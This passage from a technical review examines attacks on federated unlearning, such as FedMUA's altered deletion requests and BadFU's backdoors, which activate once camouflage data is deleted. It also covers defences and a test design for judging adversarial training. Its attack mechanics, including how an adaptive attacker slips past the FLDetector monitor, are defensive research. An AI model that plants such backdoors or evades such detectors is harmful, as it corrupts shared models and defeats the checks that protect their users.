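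Both methods let an attacker target the model after training has ended. A client that behaved honestly during training will have passed every check on its updates. The server may have a legal duty to carry out the deletion, but it cannot easily tell whether a request is genuine because it has never had the data. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models when the original training data is unavailable. According to *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026), earlier work showed that asking a model to unlearn samples it never trained on can destroy its accuracy.

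### How FedMUA chooses and alters samples

FedMUA, the attack by Chen and colleagues, makes the model misclassify one particular record belonging to another client. The attacker first works out which of its own training samples do most to help the model classify that target correctly. It estimates this with an influence function:

$$I(z, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

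Here $z=(x,y)$ is one of the attacker's samples, $z_t=(x_t,y_t)$ is the target, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result estimates how the target's loss would change if the sample counted slightly more in training. A large negative value means the sample helps the model get the target right. The attacker keeps a group of samples with the same label from those with the most negative values, because samples with different labels would partly cancel one another out.

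The attacker then changes each chosen sample $x_j$ into $x'_j = x_j - \delta_j$, subject to

$$\|x'_j - x_t\| \le \zeta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta_j\| \le \epsilon$$

The first condition brings the sample close to the target, and the second limits how far it can move. The attacker leaves the labels alone because a server could easily detect changed labels. Finally, the attacker updates its local model to carry out the supposed deletion and sends the result to the server.

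The earlier linear classifier shows why moving the samples helps the attacker. It has weights $(1,-1)$ and classifies the target $(0.6, 0.2)$ correctly with a margin of 0.4. Suppose that deleting a sample reverses one training step on it, with a learning rate of 1. If the attacker deletes a genuine sample $(0.6, -0.6)$ with the same label as the target, the target's margin falls by 0.06. If the attacker first moves the sample onto the target, the margin falls by 0.16. Three deletions of the altered sample push the margin to −0.13, so the model misclassifies the target. Three deletions of the genuine sample would leave the margin at 0.21.

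Chen and colleagues give two explanations of the effect that do not fully agree. The first is that the model forgets more about the target than it should, as in this example. The second is that the altered samples end up next to the target with a different label, which teaches the model to misclassify it. The attacker selects samples that help the model classify the target, and these usually share its label, which fits the first explanation better. The formal description fits the second, because the client removes the changes $\delta_j$ from its samples and retrains, which leaves the altered samples in its training data. If the second explanation is right, FedMUA is close to ordinary data poisoning, and the deletion request is mainly a pretext for sending a new update.

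### Success rates without a defence

Chen and colleagues' main experiments used two malicious clients, out of 20 with FedEraser and ten with KNOT. Malicious requests covered 0.3% of each attacker's own training data, which would be about nine images per attacker with 20 clients on MNIST. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over both unlearning methods and four aggregation rules. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records in two classes.

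| Dataset | Honest deletion, evenly distributed data | FedMUA, evenly distributed data | FedMUA, unevenly distributed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 7.5% | 91.2% | 70.0% |
| MNIST | 0.6% | 83.7% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4% | 92.5% | 84.0% |

On evenly distributed data, the average was 89%. Robust aggregation barely helped, with averages of 89% for the trimmed mean and 88% for both Krum and the median, compared with 92% for FedAvg. The Krum result is puzzling because Krum keeps only one client's update, so two attackers should have no influence in most rounds. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the attack still worked.

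The attack depended on choosing the right samples. When the attacker picked samples at random and moved them towards the target, the attack almost always failed on MNIST and succeeded only about 20% of the time on CIFAR-10. Finding 100 influential samples took 16 to 63 seconds on one graphics card, and altering them took about a tenth of a second.

The attack also needs a fairly large share of the clients. With one attacker among 20 clients, it succeeded more than 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on MNIST. Success fell sharply when attackers made up about 3% of the participants, even though they raised the share of malicious requests to 1%. FedMUA is therefore a more realistic threat to a small group of banks than to a network of phones. On a dataset of real credit records, which resembles Chen and colleagues' example of competing banks, the attack succeeded 55% of the time.

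### Adversarial training against FedMUA

Chen and colleagues tested FAT as a defence with different shares of perturbed samples, averaging the results over FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean. When 90% of samples were perturbed, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time, and they concluded that FAT was not effective. Perturbing that many samples with ten PGD steps would take ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

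FAT may have lowered the average ASR by 24 percentage points, from about 89% in the main experiments to 65%, under the same three aggregation rules. The written results do not specify which unlearning method the FAT test used. Without FAT, the average over those rules was 87% with FedEraser and 92% with KNOT, so the reduction would be between 22 and 27 points, depending on the method.

This estimate compares separate experiments, and another result casts doubt on it. Chen and colleagues also tested FADngs, a defence that trains clients' models to produce representations in which anomalous data stands out. They report that FADngs did better than FAT but reduced the ASR by only 20% on average. Starting from 89%, that would leave an ASR of 69% if the 20% means percentage points, or about 71% if it is a relative reduction. Both are worse than FAT's 65%. The discrepancy may arise because the FAT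 test started from a lower ASR than the main experiments, or because the FADngs figure averages over weak and strong settings of the defence, while the 65% comes from the highest share of adversarial samples.

The description of the test also gives no perturbation budget or number of PGD steps, so FAT may have been too weak to make the model robust even to evasion. It reports no error bars, and the next section considers how uncertain the 65% is.

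The results also don't include clean accuracy, which could change the conclusion. The ASR here counts every misclassified target, so some of the 65% may be mistakes that an adversarially trained model would have made without an attack. If so, FAT protected more targets from the deletion than the figure suggests.

Chen and colleagues' own defence did much better. They noticed that malicious clients sent larger gradients than honest ones in the early rounds. Their server therefore flags any client whose gradients exceed the upper quartile as suspicious and multiplies those gradients by a constant $\lambda$ to reduce their influence. The table compares the three defences.

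| Defence | Where it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAT, 90% of samples perturbed | Training on the clients | ASR of 65% on average |
| FADngs | Training on the clients | ASR reduced by 20% on average |
| Gradient scaling, $\lambda = 0.1$ | On the server, as it processes updates | ASR of 35% on Purchase, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10 |

Gradient scaling still let through more than half of the attacks on CIFAR-10. It also affects honest clients, because about a quarter of clients are above the upper quartile by definition. With 20 clients, the server would scale down about five, at least three of them honest. This may do little harm when all clients have similar data, as they did in this test. When their data differ, scaling could suppress clients with unusual records. It could also suppress clients that train adversarially, if the perturbed samples give them larger gradients than the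 rest. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker that knows the rule and keeps its gradients small.

### What could explain the weak effect

One possible explanation is that the altered samples are far outside the range that adversarial training covers. At the highest $\epsilon$, the attacker could turn its samples into exact copies of the target. Chen and colleagues also tested lower limits. The table gives the ASR averaged over both unlearning methods and the three aggregation rules in the FAT test.

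| Maximum movement towards the target | Purchase | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the distance | 92.5% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.2% |
| 60% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 78.3% |

Moving an image even 60% of the way towards an image of a different digit is a large change. The two images usually differ by the full range at some pixels, so those pixels change by 0.6, twice the usual MNIST budget. On CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is about 0.03, the gap is wider still. This suggests that adversarial training did not prepare the model for samples like these, but nobody has tested the attack with changes that fit within a normal budget.

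The size of the changes may not matter much, however, because the model only has to classify the target, which the attacker leaves untouched. In the linear example, one step of adversarial training raises the target's margin from 0.4 to 0.55, so the attacker needs four deletions instead of three to flip the prediction. One step of ordinary training on the same input would raise the margin to 0.56 and also require four deletions. Adversarial training has no special advantage here, because the attack works by changing the weights. This is an inference from a simple model, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

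If the altered samples stay in the training data with the wrong label, adversarial training could help a little. Honest clients with similar records would train on many perturbed versions of those records with correct labels, which would partly offset the effect of the attacker's samples around the target. This might explain a modest fall in attack success rate (ASR), though it is also speculative.

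A further explanation is that unlearning can erase the robustness that adversarial training created. The best evidence comes from a study of pooled data, *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024), which found that adversarially trained models became substantially easier to fool after randomly chosen training samples were deleted. These models were also more exposed to malicious deletions than ordinary ones, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to robust training's heavy reliance on its data.

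Their attack, AdvUA, makes this worse by choosing which samples to delete, without altering any data. It selects training samples that the network represents similarly to the target and that lie in the direction an evasion attack would push the target. Deleting them leaves the model with few examples in the region the evasion attack will use. The attacker then adds an ordinary perturbation to the target at test time.

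Zhao and colleagues began with images that the adversarially trained model classified correctly. After 100 training images (0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set) were deleted for each one, evasion attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on about 88% of them. Deleting the same number at random had far less effect. The attack also worked with SISA, an unlearning method that splits the training data into parts and retrains only the parts that contained deleted samples. With 50 deletions, about 66% of evasion attacks succeeded.

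These results do not carry over directly to federated learning, which Zhao and colleagues left for future work. A malicious client can delete only its own samples, and it may not have enough near the target. But it receives the global model, so it has the knowledge of the model that the main version of AdvUA assumes. FedMUA requires no perturbation at test time, so the loss of evasion robustness cannot by itself explain its success. Still, the AdvUA results show that a server cannot assume a model will stay robust after a deletion. Closely matching a retrained model does not ensure robustness either, because guarantees of a close match do not readily extend to perturbed inputs, according to *The Unseen Threat* (2026).

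### Backdoors that a deletion activates

In FedMUA, the attacker alters the samples it asks the server to delete. Lu and colleagues argue that this is less realistic than deleting real training data, because the altered samples may never have been part of the training set. In their attack, BadFU, the client asks the server to delete only samples that the client trained on.

The malicious client prepares two sets of images with the same trigger. It gives the first set a label of its choice, which plants a backdoor. The second set keeps its correct labels and serves as camouflage, because it trains the model to ignore the trigger. The backdoor stays mostly dormant while both sets are in the training data. The client then asks the server to delete the camouflage, and the backdoor becomes active.

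The earlier calculation for a linear model explains how this works. When a round includes $h$ correctly labelled images with the trigger and $q$ poisoned ones, the margin on triggered images settles at $\ln(h/q)$. Honest clients supplied the correctly labelled images as a defence in that example, but here the attacker supplies them as camouflage. With two camouflage images for every poisoned one, the margin is 0.69, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 67%. Deleting the camouflage images reduces $h$ to zero, so nothing counteracts the poisoned images.

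Lu and colleagues tested BadFU with one malicious client out of five. That client added the trigger to less than 2% of all the training data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when the trigger was a small patch.

| Dataset and aggregation rule | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, median | 1.14% | 84.04% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 1.42% | 94.27% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 6.55% | 96.33% |
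| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 7.16% | 76.97% |

Robust aggregation made the attack harder to notice. With plain averaging, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was already 21.6% before the deletion. Clean accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points in any row of the table, and an honest client's deletion request did not activate the backdoor.

Full retraining, normally the safest form of unlearning, did not stop the attack. In a test with plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.3% after retraining and 90.8% after FedEraser. With a different network, the rates were 91.0% and 49.2%. Retraining removes the camouflage completely but keeps the poisoned images, because the attacker never asked for their deletion. FedEraser seems to leave some of the camouflage's influence in place.

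Lu and colleagues did not test FAT against BadFU. The results on pooled data suggest that training with ordinary pixel-value perturbations would do little against a small patch, though it might weaken the faint blended image that Lu and colleagues also used as a trigger. Honest clients would struggle to train against reconstructed triggers, as in FLIP, because the camouflage hides the trigger from them until the deletion. The trigger-search tool Neural Cleanse did not flag the attacker's class in the camouflaged model, but this is weak evidence that the camouflage works, because the tool also missed an ordinary backdoor and raised a false alarm on a clean model. After the deletion the trigger should be easier to find, so honest clients might still remove the backdoor if they resumed training.

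*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a newer attack in which every poisoned image has its correct label and the backdoor stays dormant until data is deleted. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, and the paper does not present the attack as federated. Adversarial training could help such an attacker, since Weng and colleagues found that it made attacks using patch triggers on correctly labelled images more successful. With a fainter trigger, adversarial training could instead hinder the attack.

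### Protecting the unlearning process

Because these attacks take effect during unlearning, a defence that acts at that stage seems more promising than one that ends with training. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents one such defence, UnlearnGuard, against a different attack called BadUnlearn. It assumes that the server has identified some malicious clients and wants to remove their influence, but that other malicious clients, which behaved honestly during training, remain in the federation. These remaining clients send updates that steer the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one.

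With UnlearnGuard, the server stores every client's updates during training and uses them to estimate what each remaining client would send during unlearning. It accepts an estimate $\bar g$ if

$$\max_{t_1}\big\|\bar g-\tilde g^{\,t_1}\big\| \;\le\; \max_{t_2,t_3}\big\|\tilde g^{\,t_2}-\tilde g^{\,t_3}\big\|$$

where $\tilde g^{\,t}$ is the client's stored update from round $t$ and the comparison covers the last few rounds. In other words, the estimate must be no further from the stored updates than those updates are from one another. If it fails, the server asks the client for a new update. A second version compares the directions of the updates and rescales each estimate to a typical size.

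The tests used MNIST and 100 clients. The server removed 20 malicious clients, and a fifth of the remaining 80 then attacked the unlearning process. The table shows the rebuilt model's error rate on test images. FedRecover is an earlier method that also combines estimated updates with new ones from clients.

| Aggregation rule | FedRecover | UnlearnGuard, distance | UnlearnGuard, direction |
|---|---|---|---|
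| FedAvg | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 23% | 14% | 6% |

The direction version came close to the ideal of retraining from scratch, which gave error rates of 5% to 7%, but the reason is less clear. As printed, the direction version's test accepts an estimate that points in exactly the opposite direction to the stored updates, so the test may not be what stops the attack. Rescaling may help, or the server may ask clients for so few new updates that attackers have little chance to interfere. The proof that UnlearnGuard stays close to a retrained model assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Storage is another obstacle, as even these experiments needed up to 200 gigabytes.

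Wang and colleagues did not test adversarial training or attacks made through deletion requests. UnlearnGuard would probably not stop BadFU, because it is designed to reproduce the result of retraining from scratch, and retraining activates BadFU's backdoor. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes a more suitable defence, robustFU, which generates "conflict samples" and reweights updates to resist adversarial deletion requests.

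Research from 2026 has mostly added new attacks. Sheng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage*, showed that even a genuine request can expose a client to attack. Another client can use the change in the model to reconstruct the deleted data, then stop the model from forgetting that data or make it perform worse on it. For language models, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that uses only legitimate deletion requests to damage the model's knowledge of something none of the requests mention. None of this work appears to test FAT again, so the 65% reported by Chen and colleagues remains the only direct measurement.

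## How to test whether the defence lowers attack success

An organisation deciding whether to rely on adversarial training against poisoning will need to run its own test, because published results use different attacks, settings and definitions of attack success rate (ASR). The test has to show whether ASR falls and, if so, whether adversarial training caused the drop.

### Fix the attack and the measure

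The tester first writes down what the attacker wants, knows and controls. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that nobody can prove a claimed defence wrong without such a statement. Their checklist covers evasion, but most of it also applies to poisoning.

For a backdoor, the statement might specify 100 clients, ten of them malicious, with ten clients selected at random per round. The attack would succeed when the model assigns the attacker's class to a triggered image from any other class. Images already in the attacker's class are excluded because they would count as successes even if the backdoor had failed. With ten equally common classes, including them would give a perfect, unpoisoned model an attack success rate of 10%.

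The tester also decides in advance which rounds to score. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the mean and spread of the attack success rate (ASR) over the last tenth of training, along with clean accuracy. In one of the paper's tests, a backdoor attack on shopping records reached a high ASR at one poisoning rate, but clean accuracy collapsed there too, so users would have noticed the drop.

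Even an average over late rounds can hide brief failures. Dao and colleagues tested an aggregation rule that tries to reverse the direction of malicious updates. Against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack but had peaked at 100%. If the server might deploy the model from any round, the test should also report the peak. They also found that most attack code adds the trigger after preprocessing the image. A real attacker can change only the original image, so the test should add the trigger before preprocessing.

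### Run four arms

Adversarial training and robust aggregation can each help or harm, so the test needs every combination of the two.

| Arm | Client training | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Ordinary | Plain averaging |
| Adversarial training alone | Adversarial | Plain averaging |
| Robust aggregation alone | Ordinary | Robust rule, such as the trimmed mean |
| Both | Adversarial | The same robust rule |

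All four arms should use the same data split, starting model and sequence of selected clients. Each arm runs once with the attack and once without. The runs without the attack give the clean accuracy of each defence and show whether the trigger already works on an unpoisoned model, as optimised triggers sometimes do.

If a server already uses robust aggregation, the test should compare adversarial training plus robust aggregation with robust aggregation alone. A comparison with no defence would also include the effect of the aggregation rule, which can lower or raise attack success. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, a fixed trigger succeeded more often under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging.

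If the defence also rejects uncertain inputs, as FLIP does, the tester should run it with and without rejection. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how clean accuracy changes with the rejection threshold.

#### Equal computation

Adversarial training multiplies each client's computation, so the tester should compare models trained with and without it twice, once with equal numbers of rounds and once with equal computation. Neither comparison is enough by itself, because equal rounds leave the defended model with more computation, while equal computation leaves the undefended model with more rounds, which give attackers more chances to poison it.

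Comparing a defence with an alternative that uses the same resources can reverse the conclusion about its value. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, examined FedRecover, which rebuilds a poisoned model partly from estimated updates. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining without the malicious clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

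#### Equal clean accuracy

Adversarial training may lower the attack success rate (ASR) only because the model learns less overall, including less of the backdoor. To check this, the tester can save several versions of the ordinary model during training and compare the ASR of ordinary and adversarially trained models with similar clean accuracy. An ordinary model saved early has also had less exposure to the attack, so a second control, such as a smaller network trained for the full number of rounds, makes the comparison more reliable.

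### Vary the ratio and the budget separately

A higher ratio may achieve little if every perturbation is far smaller than the trigger. Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training against FedMUA but reported results only for different ratios, so we can't tell whether a larger perturbation budget would have worked better.

A practical design for CIFAR-10 starts from a ratio of 0.5 and a budget of 8/255. The first sweep holds the budget at 8/255 and varies the ratio across 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The second holds the ratio at 0.5 and varies the budget across 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Together they need nine configurations, compared with 25 for testing every combination.

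Two sweeps can still miss an interaction, such as the one between the budget and the share of clients training adversarially in the *RobQFL* experiments. Testing the highest ratio with the highest budget would reveal some of these interactions and add only one configuration.

The PGD step size has to increase with the budget. Ten steps of 1/255 can move a pixel by at most 10/255, so PGD starting from the original image could not reach the limit of a 16/255 budget. The sweep would then seem to show that larger budgets make no difference.

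### Vary the attackers and the data

Tests should cover the share of malicious clients the organisation expects and a higher share. Chen, Zhao and colleagues consider 1% to 10% realistic for large networks of devices. Many experiments instead place a fixed number of attackers in every round, which can imply a very different threat. If each round selects ten of 100 clients at random, about 70 of the 100 would have to be malicious for 99% of rounds to include at least four attackers. A fixed number per round is still useful as a stress test and realistic for a small federation whose members all take part in every round.

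Scale can determine whether an attack works at all. Khan and colleagues tested untargeted poisoning on a language task with about 300,000 clients. When fewer than 2% of the clients were malicious, the attack had no effect, even with plain averaging. Adversarial training could not have lowered attack success in that test, although a backdoor might need far fewer malicious clients.

The measured effect of an attack also depends on how the tester divides the data among clients. One common method splits clients into groups and gives each group more examples of a particular class, so clients in the same group have similar data. Another draws each client's class mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the mixes are. Khan and colleagues tried both on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean. At the most uneven setting of each, poisoning lowered accuracy from 84%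 to 75% with grouped data and from 86% to 59% with Dirichlet data. Both kinds of data are "non-IID", so a reader given only that description could not tell which result to expect.

Results vary just as much between datasets. With a fifth of the clients malicious, the same kind of attack reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed, about 30% used only MNIST. Only 4% reported results for individual clients, though averages can hide clients that a defence fails to protect.

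### Measure before and after unlearning

If clients can request deletions, the tester should measure ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three points: before any deletion, after an honest deletion, and after a malicious deletion of the same size. The honest deletion shows how much damage unlearning does by itself. BadFU's backdoor is dormant before the deletion, so a test that stopped there would miss it.

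For FedMUA, the tester should choose targets that the models in all four arms classify correctly before the deletion. Otherwise a less accurate model starts with a higher ASR. The tester should attack the targets one at a time, each from a fresh copy of the trained model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of simultaneous targets from one to nine lowered FedMUA's success by about 45% on average, so attacking all the targets together would make the defence look more effective.

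The same paper provides a check on the attack code. FedMUA succeeded every time in all the settings tested when half of the clients were malicious. If a tester's version fails under those conditions without a defence, a low attack success rate (ASR) elsewhere is probably due to a mistake in the attack code.

### Include an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences against evasion and concluded that a convincing claim of robustness requires strong adaptive testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve defences for language models, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

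Khan and colleagues attacked FLDetector, a federated learning defence that looks for malicious clients. It predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and flags the client as suspicious if the real update is too different. Their attacker calculated the same prediction and added a harmful change about as large as an ordinary prediction error. At least some malicious clients escaped detection in all but one of the combinations tested.

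Against adversarial training, a backdoor attacker could:

- leave its own samples unperturbed;
- train a private copy of the model adversarially and choose a trigger that works on it;
- use a trigger that the training perturbations do not resemble;
- keep its updates within the range of those that adversarially trained clients normally send.

An attacker using deletion requests could use an adversarially trained model, instead of an ordinary one, to choose its samples. Dao and colleagues' benchmark assumes that the attacker does not know the server's aggregation rule, so a good score on it would not replace this part of the test.

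The tester should combine the results target by target, counting a target as lost if any version of the attack succeeds on it. Two attacks that each succeed on 60% of targets have a combined attack success rate of 60% if they succeed on the same targets, and 100% if at least one of them succeeds on every target. Reporting only the better attack's average would give 60% in both cases.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking that stronger attacks succeed more often. This check is less conclusive in federated poisoning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues often found that the attack success rate fell at some higher poisoning rates, perhaps because of which clients the server happened to select. A tester who sees such a dip should repeat the run before concluding that the code has a bug.

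### What 40 targets can show

Suppose an attack succeeds on 26 of 40 independent targets, an ASR of 65%. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.65$, $n=40$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from about 50% to 78%, so the defence might stop half of the attacks or fewer than a quarter. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 350 targets.

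This calculation applies only approximately to FedMUA. Chen and colleagues drew 40 targets, which would allow ASRs such as 62.5%, but the ASRs they list for individual settings are all multiples of 5%. If each setting used only 20 targets, the interval around 65% would be 43% to 82%.

Their 65% is also an average over three aggregation rules, which may or may not make it more precise. If 40 targets gave independent results under each rule, there would be 120 results and the interval would narrow to between 56% and 73%. If the same targets fell under every rule, the average would contain no more information than one rule. In general, $k$ settings with $n$ targets each are worth about

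$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{kn}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent results, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a target's results in different settings. With $\rho=0.5$, the 120 results are worth 60 and the interval is 52% to 76%.

The difference between two attack success rates (ASRs) is less certain than either rate. If an attack succeeds on 36 of 40 targets without a defence and on 24 of another 40 with it, ASR falls by 30 points, but the confidence interval for that fall is about 11 to 47 points. Using the same targets in both arms usually makes the comparison more precise, provided the analysis pairs the results by target.

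Testing a backdoor on a single trained model can greatly overstate the precision of the result, because another training run, with different clients selected, may produce a very different model. CIFAR-10's 9,000 test images outside the attacker's target class are enough to measure one model's attack success rate to within about one point. But if five runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for their mean extends about 12 points either way. Testing 40 deletion targets has the same problem if every attack starts from one trained model.

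### An invented example

In an invented example, a backdoor attack on a ten-class image model has an ASR of 90% without a defence and 60% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy falls from 84% to 72%, and enough repeated runs confirm that both changes are real. Adversarial training might have weakened the backdoor specifically, or it might have produced a model that learns everything less well. The table lists further results that would support each explanation.

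| Further measurement | Backdoor specifically weakened | Model generally weaker |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of ordinary models with 72% clean accuracy | 88% | 61% |
| Triggered images the defended model classifies correctly | 29% | 12% |
| ASR of the defended model after twice as many rounds | 60% | 84% |

The first row is the most informative. If ordinary models with the same clean accuracy have almost the same ASR, adversarial training has not lowered ASR beyond what a loss of accuracy alone would.

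The second row shows what happens to the 40% of triggered images that the model no longer assigns to the attacker's class. If the trigger has stopped affecting them, the model should classify about 72% of them correctly, which is 29% of all triggered images. A figure of 12% means that the model still misclassified most of that 40%.

The third row checks whether the model has simply not finished learning, as in Granziol's experiments.

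Even a defence that passes all three checks may reduce clean accuracy too much to be worth using. Suppose the model receives 10,000 images and 1% carry the trigger. The defence prevents 30 of the 90 attacks that would otherwise succeed, but the 12-point loss in clean accuracy causes 1,188 more mistakes on the other images, or about 40 for each attack prevented. If 10% of the images carried the trigger, the defence would cause fewer than four extra mistakes for each attack prevented.

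Results from the other arms could still change the decision. If robust aggregation alone also reduced ASR to 60% but kept clean accuracy at 82%, it would prevent the same 30 attacks with 198 extra mistakes. Adversarial training would then be worth adding only if the arm with both defences had a clearly lower ASR than robust aggregation alone.
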